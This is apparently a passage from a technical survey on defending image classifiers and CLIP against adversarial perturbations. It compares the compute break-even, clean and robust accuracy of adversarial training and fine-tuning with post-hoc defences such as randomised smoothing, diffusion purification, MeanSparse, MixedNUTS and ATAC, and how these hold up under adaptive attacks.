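Some organisations may have to validate a model again whenever it changes. Adding a wrapper instead of retraining does not avoid this, because the wrapper also changes the system's answers, so the earlier validation no longer covers the whole system. A wrapper can also make validation harder. In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) studied a classifier at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, whose inputs first pass through a normalisation step that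 depends on the input itself. Tools that prove robustness mathematically need special methods for the operations in this step, so the group tested the classifier with attacks instead. A learned purifier in front of a network would probably cause similar trouble, whereas retraining changes only the network's weights, not its operations.

A tight deadline rules out training a large model from scratch but not fine-tuning one. Wang, Xie and colleagues took about a week to train their CLIP model on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. Adversarial tuning of a LLaVA system built on it took about a day and a half on four machines with eight graphics processors (GPUs) each. Xing and colleagues ran all their fine-tuning experiments on a single GPU. A simple input filter would be even quicker to install and could protect a system while fine-tuning runs.

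### The break-even point

Adversarial training adds compute once, during training, while a post-hoc defence adds it on every query, so which uses less in total depends on how many queries the model will answer.

With a K-step attack, each training update takes K + 1 forward-backward passes: K to find the perturbation and one to change the weights. Ordinary training needs only the last one. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so a forward-backward pass counts as three forward passes, and a ten-step attack adds 30 for each training example. Suppose that training goes through N examples, counting repeats, that the attack adds a forward passes to each, and that the post-hoc defence adds c to each query. The two costs are equal after

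Q = N · a / c queries.

If training processes N = 100 million images, roughly 80 epochs of ImageNet, the attack adds 3 billion forward passes. A defence that adds 25 forward passes per query exceeds this total after 120 million queries. A service that handles a million queries a day would reach that point in four months, while a laboratory tool that handles a thousand a day would need more than 300 years.

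Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted the passes more exactly. The attack needs gradients only for the image, not the weights, so each step takes about as much computation as two forward passes instead of three. By their count, TRADES training with a ten-step attack takes the equivalent of 27 forward passes per example, against 3 for ordinary training. The 24 extra passes lower the break-even from 120 million queries to 96 million. Someone who already has a finished model and trains a robust replacement needs all 27, which puts the break-even at 108 million.

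The table applies the simpler count to three training runs. The second is the CIFAR-10 run by Bartoldson and colleagues, which used 500 million training examples and produced the top entry on the RobustBench leaderboard. The third is adversarial fine-tuning of a finished model for two passes through ImageNet, at 33 forward passes per example. The columns for the fastest and slowest defence use 2 and 518 times the running time of the model alone, the range that Croce, Gowal and colleagues measured.

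| Training run | Added forward passes | Break-even, fastest defence | Break-even, 25 extra passes | Break-even, slowest defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million examples | 3 billion | 3 billion queries | 120 million | 5.8 million |
| 500 million examples | 15 billion | 15 billion queries | 600 million | 29 million |
| Fine-tuning, 2.4 million examples | 80 million | 80 million queries | 3.2 million | 0.15 million |

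These figures assume that the robust network is no larger than the frozen one. The most robust networks are often very large, so they need more computation per query, but some of that extra size is avoidable. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network half the size needs only about 10% more training computation to reach the same robustness. They also trained a network with 79 million weights that was more robust than the previous record holder, which had 267 million. The calculation also leaves out the computation needed to train a purifier and, more importantly, assumes that both defences work equally well.

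### What large robust training runs cost

The record CIFAR-10 run took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues equate 10³⁰ operations with about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading GPUs of 2024. At that rate, the record run would take one GPU a month or two. In practice, GPUs train below their peak speed, so the true figure is higher, but a company could easily afford it.

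Adversarial training takes much more computation on larger images and broader tasks. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a large image network on billions of examples, most of them shrunk to 84 pixels a side to save computation. The network reached 83.9% clean and 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet, beating the previous robust record by 11.4 points. For models like CLIP, which already take a lot of computing to train, Wang, Xie and colleagues write that adversarial training often adds five to ten times the computation.

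Adding computation to adversarial training also brings diminishing returns. Debenedetti et al. (2024), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than ordinary training. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, matching human performance on CIFAR-10 with current methods would take 10³⁰ operations. Even with unlimited computation, robust accuracy would stay near 90%, because some of the allowed perturbations change what people see in the picture.

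Computing time is a poor reason to avoid retraining GNNs as small as those that researchers train on Cora. Ai, Zhu and colleagues found in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness of GNNs against Structural Attacks* that existing robust GNNs train less than half as fast as a plain GCN, but that their own two training strategies were about as fast as the GCN.

### Fine-tuning with little data

Adversarial fine-tuning needs access to the weights, but it avoids most of the cost of a full training run.

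The CERN study is an example with very little data. The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, uses bent crystals to steer stray particles into an absorber. Operators rotate a crystal until it lines up, and a small network helps them by sorting stretches of two radiation signals into three classes. Experts had labelled 1,689 stretches, of which 296 formed the test set. The "attacker" represents the worst plausible noise. It may add the same disturbance to both signals and a smaller one to each separately, with limits set relative to each signal's standard deviation.

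| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| Robust accuracy, noise limit 0.05 shared + 0.01 separate | 87.2% | 91.9% |
| Robust accuracy, noise limit 0.10 + 0.02 | 79.4% | 86.2% |
| Robust accuracy, noise limit 0.20 + 0.04 | 39.2% | 57.8% |

The gain of 0.4 points in clean accuracy is a single test example, so the study shows that fine-tuning did no measurable harm, but not that it helped. The gains in robust accuracy, from 4.7 to 18.6 points, correspond to between 14 and 55 examples. They were measured with PGD, the same kind of attack used in the fine-tuning, and a stronger attack might reduce them. At the middle noise limit, Fink and colleagues also ran PGD on the original network with two software libraries and got robust accuracies of 79.4% and 83.8%, a gap almost as large as the smallest gain.

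Fink and colleagues suggest that the perturbed examples acted as extra training data, which would matter most when real data are scarce. This fits Tsipras and colleagues' finding that adversarial training sometimes improves clean accuracy on small training sets. The kind of perturbation may matter too, because noise in a radiation signal occurs in normal operation, so learning to ignore it can help on ordinary data, as training on rotated photographs did for Raghunathan and colleagues. Fink and colleagues also report, without giving figures, that fine-tuning gave better clean and robust accuracy than full adversarial training.

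### Fine-tuning CLIP

CLIP has one encoder that turns an image into a vector and another that does the same for text. To classify an image, it compares the image's vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest. It can therefore sort images into classes it was not trained to recognise, which is called zero-shot classification. Without a defence, CLIP's robust accuracy is close to zero.

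TeCoA, published in 2023, was the first method to make CLIP's zero-shot classification more robust. It perturbs ImageNet images with PGD and trains the image encoder to keep each perturbed image closest to the text for its correct class. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that TeCoA trains with only the names of ImageNet classes, so it can distort the encoder's outputs for everything else. They also note that its training objective depends only on the direction of the image vector, whereas systems like LLaVA use its length as well.

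FARE ignores classes and text. If φ is the encoder being trained and φ₀ the original CLIP encoder, it minimises, over all training images x,

max over z of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

where z ranges over the allowed perturbations of x. The perturbed image should produce the vector that the original encoder gave for the clean one. The clean image is itself one of the allowed z, so a small loss also guarantees that the encoder's output for clean images has hardly moved.

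Schlarmann and colleagues trained both methods for two passes through ImageNet with ten-step PGD, which they put at about 0.2% of the computation for CLIP's original training. They then measured accuracy on ImageNet and on 13 other datasets:

| Encoder (training budget) | Clean accuracy, ImageNet | Clean accuracy, other datasets | Robust accuracy, other datasets, 2/255 | Robust accuracy, other datasets, 4/255 |
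|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.2% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE (2/255) | 74.2% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 75.2% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE (4/255) | 70.4% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

TeCoA's higher accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures comes from training on ImageNet labels. On the other datasets it loses 13 to 19 points of clean accuracy, while FARE loses 6 to 12. Fine-tuning saves computation, but the clean accuracy it loses is within the range reported for full adversarial training.

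Later methods have improved the balance between clean and robust accuracy only a little. Xing and colleagues trained CLIP on perturbed web images, keeping its original objective of matching images with their captions. They compared their method with four others on a smaller CLIP model and 14 datasets, with a perturbation budget of only 1/255. Clean accuracy was 62.0% for the original model, 59.5% for FARE, 51.4% for TeCoA and 55.8% for the new method. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 21.0% for FARE, 32.2% for TeCoA and 37.7% for the new method. At 4/255, the new method's robust accuracy fell to about 4%.

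Their comparison also shows why the choice of attack matters. TGA-ZSR, a method from 2024, had the highest robust accuracy of the four earlier methods under PGD, 37.9%, but only 0.07% under AutoAttack.

Researchers disagree about whether this adversarial fine-tuning takes too much compute. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) calls it cost-effective, while *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning the whole image encoder as computationally demanding and tests a variant that trains far fewer parameters. Both can be right, since the procedure takes much less compute than training CLIP but more than ordinary fine-tuning.

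The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the task. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), encoders fine-tuned with FARE or TeCoA were better than the originals at judging how similar two images are, even on clean images. Small perturbations hardly affect how similar two pictures look to people, so the same behaviour makes an encoder both robust and accurate on this task.

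### When only retraining works

Poisoning is the clearest case for retraining, because the trained model is itself faulty. Ai and colleagues study poisoning on graphs, in a setting where the defender has only the manipulated graph and doesn't know which edges the attacker changed. Their remedy is to train the GNN differently.

Fine-tuning may also fall short when a model has to be robust and still handle a wide range of images. Wang, Xie and colleagues compared ΔCLIP, which they trained adversarially from the start, with CLIP encoders fine-tuned with TeCoA and FARE at 4/255. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, the original CLIP had 70.8% clean accuracy, the fine-tuned encoders about 20% and 24%, and ΔCLIP 46.1%. On pictures of car models, ΔCLIP had 88.0% robust accuracy at 4/255, against 12.7% for the better of the two fine-tuned encoders. The researchers suspect that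 the fine-tuned encoders adapted too closely to ImageNet.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because ΔCLIP is a larger network that uses higher-resolution images and learned from different data. Its advantage also didn't extend to satellite images, where its robust accuracy was only 5.0%, below that of both fine-tuned encoders.

A failed experiment by the same group is stronger evidence that some models need robust training from the start. When they trained LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder to answer correctly about perturbed images, they got "a completely crashed model". The same training worked with ΔCLIP as the encoder, and raised accuracy on questions about images perturbed by up to 8/255 from 41.1% to 52.4%.

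## How can a frozen image classifier be defended, and what does that cost?

Defences for a frozen image classifier include randomised smoothing, purification, MeanSparse, MixedNUTS and several newer methods that correct CLIP's image vectors. Smoothing and purification now often use a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. The costs of these defences differ widely.

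| Defence | Clean accuracy lost | Computation for each prediction | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over noisy copies, with a diffusion model as denoiser | 6 to 29 points on ImageNet, depending on the noise | One denoiser run and one classifier run per copy, usually for 100 copies or more | The classifier's answers |
| Purification with a diffusion model (DiffPure) | About 4 to 6 points on CIFAR-10 | Many denoising steps, then one classifier run | The classifier's answers |
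| MeanSparse | Less than 0.1 points beyond the loss from adversarial training | 2 to 3% more than the network alone | The inside of an adversarially trained network, and its training images |
| MixedNUTS | Less than with its robust network alone | One run of each of two networks | Output scores of an accurate network and a robust one |
| Corrections of CLIP's image vectors | 2 to 4 points on average over 13 datasets | Five to six times the running time of CLIP alone | Image vectors, and for some methods weights and gradients |

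MeanSparse and MixedNUTS look like the least demanding options, but both need a network that has already been trained for robustness. The other three methods start from an ordinarily trained network.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing turns a classifier f into a new classifier g. For an image x, g returns the class that f gives most often to noisy versions of x:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P( f(x + ε) = c ), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

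Every colour value gets its own normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. A small adversarial perturbation shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only some of the votes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, calculated the limit exactly. If the most frequent class has probability pA and the runner-up has probability pB, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

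R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

can change g's answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because a standard normal variable lies below 1.28 in 90% of cases.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and f labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog". Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

In the proof, the worst classifier that would produce these votes has a flat boundary between cat and dog, at right angles to the attacker's perturbation and 1.28 standard deviations away from the image. A perturbation of length 0.5, or one standard deviation, leaves the image 0.28 standard deviations from the boundary, where "cat" still gets 61% of the votes. At length 0.64 the vote is tied. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

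These radii are small compared with the budgets used for adversarial training. Changing every colour value of a 224×224 ImageNet image by 4/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 6.1. A certificate with a radius of 0.5 covers a uniform change of only about a third of 1/255, though it also covers much larger changes to a few pixels. Certified accuracies at such radii and robust accuracies on the ℓ∞ leaderboards therefore measure robustness to different threats.

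The two probabilities have no exact formula for a neural network, so the defender must estimate them from samples. To classify an image, Cohen and colleagues' procedure counts the labels given to n noisy copies and abstains if the leading class is not clearly ahead. To certify an image, it picks a likely winning class from 100 copies, then uses 100,000 more to compute a lower limit for pA with 99.9% confidence. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the certified radius is only about four times σ.

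On ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network, a prediction using 100 copies of the image took 0.15 seconds, and the system abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An attacker can cause more abstentions by moving an image to a point where the vote is almost tied. Computing a certificate took 110 seconds, but a deployed system needs one only when someone wants a proof for a particular image. Voting with 100 copies adds 99 classifier runs to each query. By the earlier break-even calculation, after about 30 million queries this extra computation exceeds the computation spent on attacks in a training run of 100 million examples.

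### Why an ordinary classifier needs a denoiser

The theorem holds for any classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier can recognise images with heavy noise added. Ordinary training doesn't include such images, and at moderate noise levels the distribution of noisy images barely overlaps with that of natural ones. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks on noisy images, which makes smoothing, in its original form, a training-time defence.

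In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) applied smoothing to an ordinary ResNet-50 that was not trained on noisy images. It had 12% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 4% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. Putting a denoiser D in front of the frozen network, so that it classified D(x + ε) instead of x + ε, raised clean accuracy to 60% and certified accuracy to 33%. A ResNet-50 trained on noisy images reached 70% and 52% in the same comparison.

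This denoiser has an easier task than most purifiers because it removes random noise from a distribution the defender chose, rather than a perturbation an attacker chose. The theorem applies to the denoiser and the frozen classifier as a single function, so the certificate covers the two together.

Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser with two objectives. The first makes the denoised picture resemble the original. The second makes the frozen classifier give the denoised picture the same label as the original, which requires gradients through the classifier. On ImageNet, training with the first objective and then fine-tuning with the second gave the best certificates, although the resulting pictures contained strange artefacts. For a defender who can only query the classifier, they fine-tuned the denoiser on a substitute network, which lowered clean accuracy from 60% to 56% and certified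 accuracy from 33% to 31%.

Salman and colleagues also put denoisers in front of commercial image recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, without any knowledge of the underlying models. In a test on 100 images, the denoisers raised certified accuracy for all four services. The price of queries limited the test to 100 per image, and a customer who pays per query would face the same expense for every image.

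### Ready-made denoisers and the effect of σ

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, removed the need to train a denoiser by using a diffusion model. Diffusion models learn to recover images from noise of many strengths, and good ones are publicly available. At a given step of the diffusion process, the image is √α times the original plus noise with variance 1 − α. The defender finds the step at which (1 − α)/α equals σ², multiplies the classifier's noisy input by √α and runs the diffusion model once to remove the noise.

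On ImageNet they combined a diffusion model with BEiT, a large classifier that has 88.6% accuracy without a defence. The table compares the result with the ResNet-50 that Cohen and colleagues trained on noisy images.

| σ | Clean accuracy, ResNet-50 trained on noise | Clean accuracy, frozen BEiT with denoiser | Certified accuracy of BEiT, radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
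| 0.25 | 67% | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 44% | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 29.5% |

More noise makes larger radii possible but hides more of the image. For BEiT, the loss of clean accuracy grows from 5.8 points at σ = 0.25 to 11.5 at σ = 0.5 and 28.6 at σ = 1. The zeros appear where the radius is too large to prove with the available number of samples. Carlini and colleagues used 1,000 test images, so each accuracy could be off by up to three points.

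The frozen system's certified accuracy of 71.1% at radius 0.5 was 14 points above the previous best, which came from networks trained specifically for smoothing. But BEiT is much larger than those networks and learned from more data, so the gap doesn't reflect the choice between training and post-hoc defence alone. CIFAR-10 experiments better separate the effect of that choice from the effect of model size and data. At σ = 0.25, the clean accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 trained only on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.2% to 83.8%, and its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 55.7%. A larger classifier with extra training data fell from 97.9% to 88.1%, and its certified accuracy was 63.0%. When Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned the WideResNet on denoised images, its clean accuracy rose to 85.9% and its certified accuracy to 63.8%. So a frozen network can be competitive, but fine-tuning improved certified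 accuracy about as much as using the larger classifier and its extra data.

At high noise levels the denoiser sometimes produces a convincing picture of the wrong thing, which researchers call hallucination. Running the diffusion model step by step makes this worse, because every step adds fresh noise and the model has to fill in more detail. A single step gives pictures that are blurrier but more faithful to the original. A newer method that takes several steps without adding noise did better still. At σ = 1 it raised the WideResNet's clean accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it needed 35 runs of the diffusion model per copy instead of one.

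The denoiser takes up most of the running time. Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds per image for denoising and classifying on ImageNet with a fast GPU. If that applies to every noisy copy, a vote over 100 copies takes two and a half minutes, and a certificate based on 10,000 copies takes more than four hours. On CIFAR-10 the system handled 825 images per second, so a 100-copy vote takes about an eighth of a second. At these speeds, the method is practical for tiny images but hardly usable for large ones outside a laboratory.

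Later work has mostly tried to reduce the loss from hallucinated images. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) uses the classifier's confidence to identify denoised images that have lost their original meaning, discards them, and fine-tunes the classifier on the rest. This gave the best certificates among denoised-smoothing methods, but the classifier is no longer frozen. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) uses only ready-made models and no training data. It adapts a text-to-image generator to the task and uses it as the denoiser for CLIP, which gave better certificates than earlier methods that had the full training set.

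### Purification with a diffusion model

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which uses the same kind of model without a vote or a proof. It has three steps:

1. Mix the image with a moderate amount of noise, which drowns out small adversarial patterns.
2. Run the diffusion model backwards from that point, step by step, until it produces a clean-looking picture.
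3. Give this picture to the frozen classifier.

Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise makes the distributions of clean and attacked images steadily more alike. They also proved that the distance between the purified image and the clean original is at most the size of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with the amount of noise. The noise must therefore be strong enough to remove the attack but weak enough to preserve the content of the picture.

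DiffPure expresses the amount of noise as a time t* between 0 (the original image) and 1 (pure noise). On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10, clean accuracy was 91.03% at t* = 0.075 and 89.02% at t* = 0.1. An ordinary network of this type has 94.78% on RobustBench, so purification lowers clean accuracy by 3.8 and 5.8 points respectively. Clean accuracy falls steadily as t* grows, while robust accuracy first rises and then falls. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, t* = 0.15 gave 67.79% clean accuracy, compared with 64.02% for the most robust adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the paper's comparison.

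Nie and colleagues measured 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, against 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture without extra data. They attacked the whole system on 512 test images with a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 random runs. A different attack, designed for random purifiers, left the same system with 81.40% and was clearly too weak. The 70.64% figure may also be too high. Attacks tailored to diffusion purifiers, such as *DiffAttack* (2023), later succeeded against them.

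Much of the measured robustness comes from the randomness of the cleaning process. A version that removes the noise without adding any new noise had slightly higher clean accuracy, at 90.79%, but only 39.86% robust accuracy. The random steps may make the system harder to fool, or they may only make it harder for the attack to find a good direction.

Purification has the clear advantage of not depending on one kind of attack. Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with a network adversarially trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255. Both used ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and had similar clean accuracy, 88.2% for DiffPure and 86.8% for the trained network. Against ℓ2 perturbations of length 1, DiffPure had 70.9% robust accuracy and the trained network had 19.2%. Against an attack that bends the image slightly instead of changing its colours, DiffPure had 55.0% and the trained network had 4.8%. These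 numbers come from the same evaluation as the 70.64%, so the gaps are probably smaller than they look.

To use DiffPure, the defender needs a diffusion model trained on similar pictures, but nothing from the classifier except its answers. The running time grows in proportion to t*, and Nie and colleagues call the method unsuitable for real-time tasks. They also found that diffusion models are sensitive to colour, so DiffPure doesn't help with colour distortions.

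Purification can also be combined with robust training. Nie and colleagues found that robust accuracy rose further when they fed purified images to an adversarially trained classifier instead of an ordinary one.

Most later purification methods try to keep the purified image close to the original. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) describes two of them. GDMP adds noise to drown out the perturbation, then restores the image using guidance, an additional signal that steers each denoising step. MimicDiffusion tries to make the diffusion model follow the path it would have taken from the clean image.

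*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trains a small classifier on the internal features of a frozen diffusion model, rather than using the diffusion model to clean images for an existing classifier. This takes little computation and gives meaningful robustness on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, but both clean and robust accuracy are lower than those of the best adversarially trained networks. The method also replaces the existing classifier, so it doesn't help someone who wants to keep theirs.

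### MeanSparse: filtering activations

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, start from the observation that adversarial training weakens fragile features but doesn't remove them. They suspect that small variations around a feature's average value carry little information about the picture and give an attacker room to work. MeanSparse removes those variations. For each channel, a group of activations that detect the same pattern in different places, it replaces an activation a with

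- the channel's mean μ, if a lies within α · s of μ
- a itself, otherwise

where s is the channel's standard deviation and α a setting shared by the whole network.

If a channel has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and α is 0.25, the filter replaces every activation between 0.1 and 0.3 with 0.2. An attacker who pushes a value from 0.18 to 0.27 therefore doesn't change the output. But a push from 0.29 to 0.31 changes the output from 0.2 to 0.31, a jump of 0.11 instead of 0.02. The filter helps only if such crossings are rarer than the small changes it suppresses.

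To install MeanSparse, the defender freezes the weights, inserts the filter before every activation function and runs the training set through the network once to compute the means and standard deviations. This took under two minutes for CIFAR-10 and about an hour and a half for ImageNet. The defender then tries several values of α and keeps the one that gives the highest robust accuracy while leaving clean accuracy almost unchanged. Amini and colleagues add the filter after training because its gradient is zero near the mean, where most activations lie, which would stop the network from learning.

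They applied MeanSparse to the most robust networks available at the time:

| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean accuracy, before and after | Robust accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% → 93.63% | 73.71% → 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% → 95.49% | 84.97% → 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% → 75.17% | 42.67% → 44.78% |
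| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.92% → 78.86% | 59.56% → 62.12% |

Running an attack on the filtered network took only 2 to 3% longer. If α suits the network, the filter gives small gains in robust accuracy with almost no extra computation. With α = 0.5, the ImageNet network ConvNeXt-L lost 1.1 points of clean accuracy and gained 2 points of robust accuracy, while RaWideResNet, also an ImageNet network, lost 11.8 points of clean accuracy and 9.2 points of robust accuracy.

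Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the filter hides gradients, which can make a network look more robust than it is. They report that the gain persists against attacks that use no gradients and shrinks only slightly against an attack with full knowledge of the filter. They also found that MeanSparse does not make an ordinarily trained network robust, so it can improve robust training but not replace it.

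In Bunzel's 2026 analysis of RobustBench, the most robust model in each of the four tracks is an adversarially trained network with the post-hoc filter MeanSparse added. On the main CIFAR-10 track, that network is by Bartoldson and colleagues, and MeanSparse raises its robust accuracy only from 73.7% to 75.3%.

The loss of clean accuracy in these record models is also mostly due to training. VanillaBench's 20.2-point loss for the CIFAR-100 model seems to be a mistake, because it is based on an undefended accuracy of 95.34%, identical to the one used for the same type of network on CIFAR-10. Compared with the 80.75% that VanillaBench lists for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100, the loss would be about 5.6 points. The same error probably inflates VanillaBench's average CIFAR-100 loss, so the figure for exact architecture matches is safer to use.

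### MixedNUTS: combining an accurate and a robust network

MixedNUTS takes a weighted average of the output probabilities of two trained networks, one chosen for accuracy and the other for robustness, without changing either network. For example, the robust network might have a weight of 0.6 and the accurate one 0.4. On a clean picture of a cat, the accurate network gives 95% for cat and 3% for dog, while the robust network wrongly gives 40% for cat and 50% for dog. The mixture gives 62% for cat and 31% for dog, so it classifies the picture correctly.

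Now suppose an attacker makes the accurate network give 100% to dog. If the robust network still gives 80% to cat and 10% to dog, the mixture gives 48% to cat and 46% to dog, so it is still correct. With these weights, the robust network must favor the correct class by at least 67 percentage points to outweigh the other network when that network is completely wrong. If its lead is smaller, the mixture can be wrong even when the robust network alone would be right. MixedNUTS therefore adjusts the scores with a nonlinear function before mixing them, so that confident answers from the robust network count for more.

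In Bunzel's comparison, MixedNUTS has the highest clean accuracy of the 98 robust models on the main CIFAR-10 track. Its 95.23% is 4.27 points below the 99.50% of the best undefended model. Every prediction requires running both networks, which matters if either is large. The defender also needs the output scores of both, because a label alone doesn't show how confident a network is.

### Correcting CLIP's image vectors

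Several methods from 2025 avoid adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP and intervene only when an image arrives. Test-time counterattacks (TTC) use PGD as a defence. The method is based on the assumption that an attacked image lies in a small, unfavourable region, so it searches for a perturbation that moves the image's vector as far as possible from its original position. Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, point out that nothing steers this movement towards the correct class.

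ATAC, their own method, tries to estimate the right direction. It relies on the observation that rotating or flipping a picture hardly affects CLIP's vector for a clean image but undoes part of an attack. The method works as follows:

1. Compute CLIP's vector for the image and for five altered versions: a mirror image and rotations by 15 and 30 degrees in each direction.
2. Calculate the difference between the original vector and each of the other five, and average these differences.
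3. Measure how well the five differences agree in direction with their average, using the mean cosine similarity, which is 1 for perfect agreement.
4. If the agreement exceeds 0.85, treat the image as attacked and move its vector by seven times the average difference. Otherwise, leave it unchanged.

The published formula subtracts the altered versions' vectors from the original image's vector, so the correction would move the image away from them. This contradicts the explanation that the altered versions point back to the correct class, so the sign is probably a misprint.

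The threshold keeps the method from changing clean images, whose differences tend to point in many directions. When Su and Balogh lowered the threshold to 0.7 or less, the method changed so many clean images that clean accuracy collapsed.

The comparison covered several methods on 13 datasets, using a smaller version of CLIP and ten-step PGD attacks with a budget of 4/255. For each image, R-TPT adjusts the text descriptions of the classes using 64 altered versions of the image. Running times are for 1,000 images on one GPU.

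| Method | Mean clean accuracy | Mean accuracy against PGD | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without a defence | 62.57% | 0.11% | 3.6 s |
| TTC | 58.65% | 19.74% | 20.7 s |
| R-TPT | 60.37% | 33.05% | 916 s |
| ATAC | 60.20% | 80.94% | 18.4 s |

ATAC loses 2.4 points of clean accuracy on average and at most 6 on any one dataset. TTC loses 3.9 points on average, but its effect varies more. Compared with plain CLIP, its clean accuracy is almost 23 points lower on photographs of pets and more than 10 points higher on satellite images. ATAC needs only the image vectors, but only someone with the weights can use TTC, because it needs gradients through the image encoder.

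The same comparison included encoders fine-tuned with FARE and TeCoA, which had only 46.50% and 35.63% clean accuracy. Both lost much more clean accuracy than Schlarmann and colleagues measured. Su and Balogh used encoders fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, which may explain part of the difference. Their table therefore probably overstates the advantage of leaving CLIP frozen.

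ATAC's accuracy of 80.94% against PGD is higher than its accuracy on clean images. True robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave the image unchanged. Su and Balogh's explanation is that PGD pushes the image directly away from its correct class, so the perturbation shows where that class lies, and ATAC moves in the opposite direction.

They tested this explanation on six datasets. ATAC's accuracy was 81.36% under ordinary PGD, 54.13% when the attack stopped as soon as CLIP made a mistake, and 35.44% when the attack aimed for a particular wrong class instead of away from the right one. All three attacks had the same budget, so most of ATAC's apparent robustness was specific to ordinary PGD.

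Other methods from 2025 are similar. CLIPure removes perturbations from the image vector instead of the picture, using either a diffusion model or the vector's similarity to text. FPT-Noise varies the strength of a counterattack from image to image, and Self-Calibrated Consistency corrects an attacked image by making the vectors of its altered versions agree. Like ATAC, these methods keep most of CLIP's clean accuracy without retraining it. How robust they are depends on what the attacker knows. ATAC's average accuracy fell to 7.21% under an attack that Su and Balogh designed specifically against it.

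## Do defences around frozen models survive attackers who know about them?

Most of these defences lose much of their measured robustness, and some lose all of it. Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-tested nine image defences that adapt the input or the network during inference, and all nine had lower robust accuracy than previously reported. Later re-tests of diffusion purification, MeanSparse and defences for CLIP gave similar results. Some defences still added robustness, mostly to networks that had little or none of their own.

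### Why wrappers look more robust than they are

An attack can fail because its search missed a harmful perturbation. Many wrappers make these perturbations harder to find without removing them.

Randomness is one reason a defence can look more robust than it is. If a defence adds fresh noise to every input, a perturbation that fools it on one run may fail on the next. An attacker can average over many runs, but this takes much more computation, and an evaluator who averages over too few runs is testing with a weak attack.

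Some wrappers also contain steps without a usable derivative, such as a threshold that switches a correction on or off. The attacker has to approximate these steps, and a poor approximation makes the defence look stronger than it is. An adaptive attack on one defence, which corrects the activations in every layer, was originally claimed to be infeasible, partly because the gradients were too hard to compute. Croce, Gowal and colleagues used a rough approximation and a stronger attack, which together lowered the defence's robust accuracy from 34.5% to 5.6%.

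Gradients can shrink towards zero or grow extremely large as they pass through many optimisation steps. Long optimisation also slows testing. A test that takes an hour on the bare network takes about a week with a defence that runs 176 times slower.

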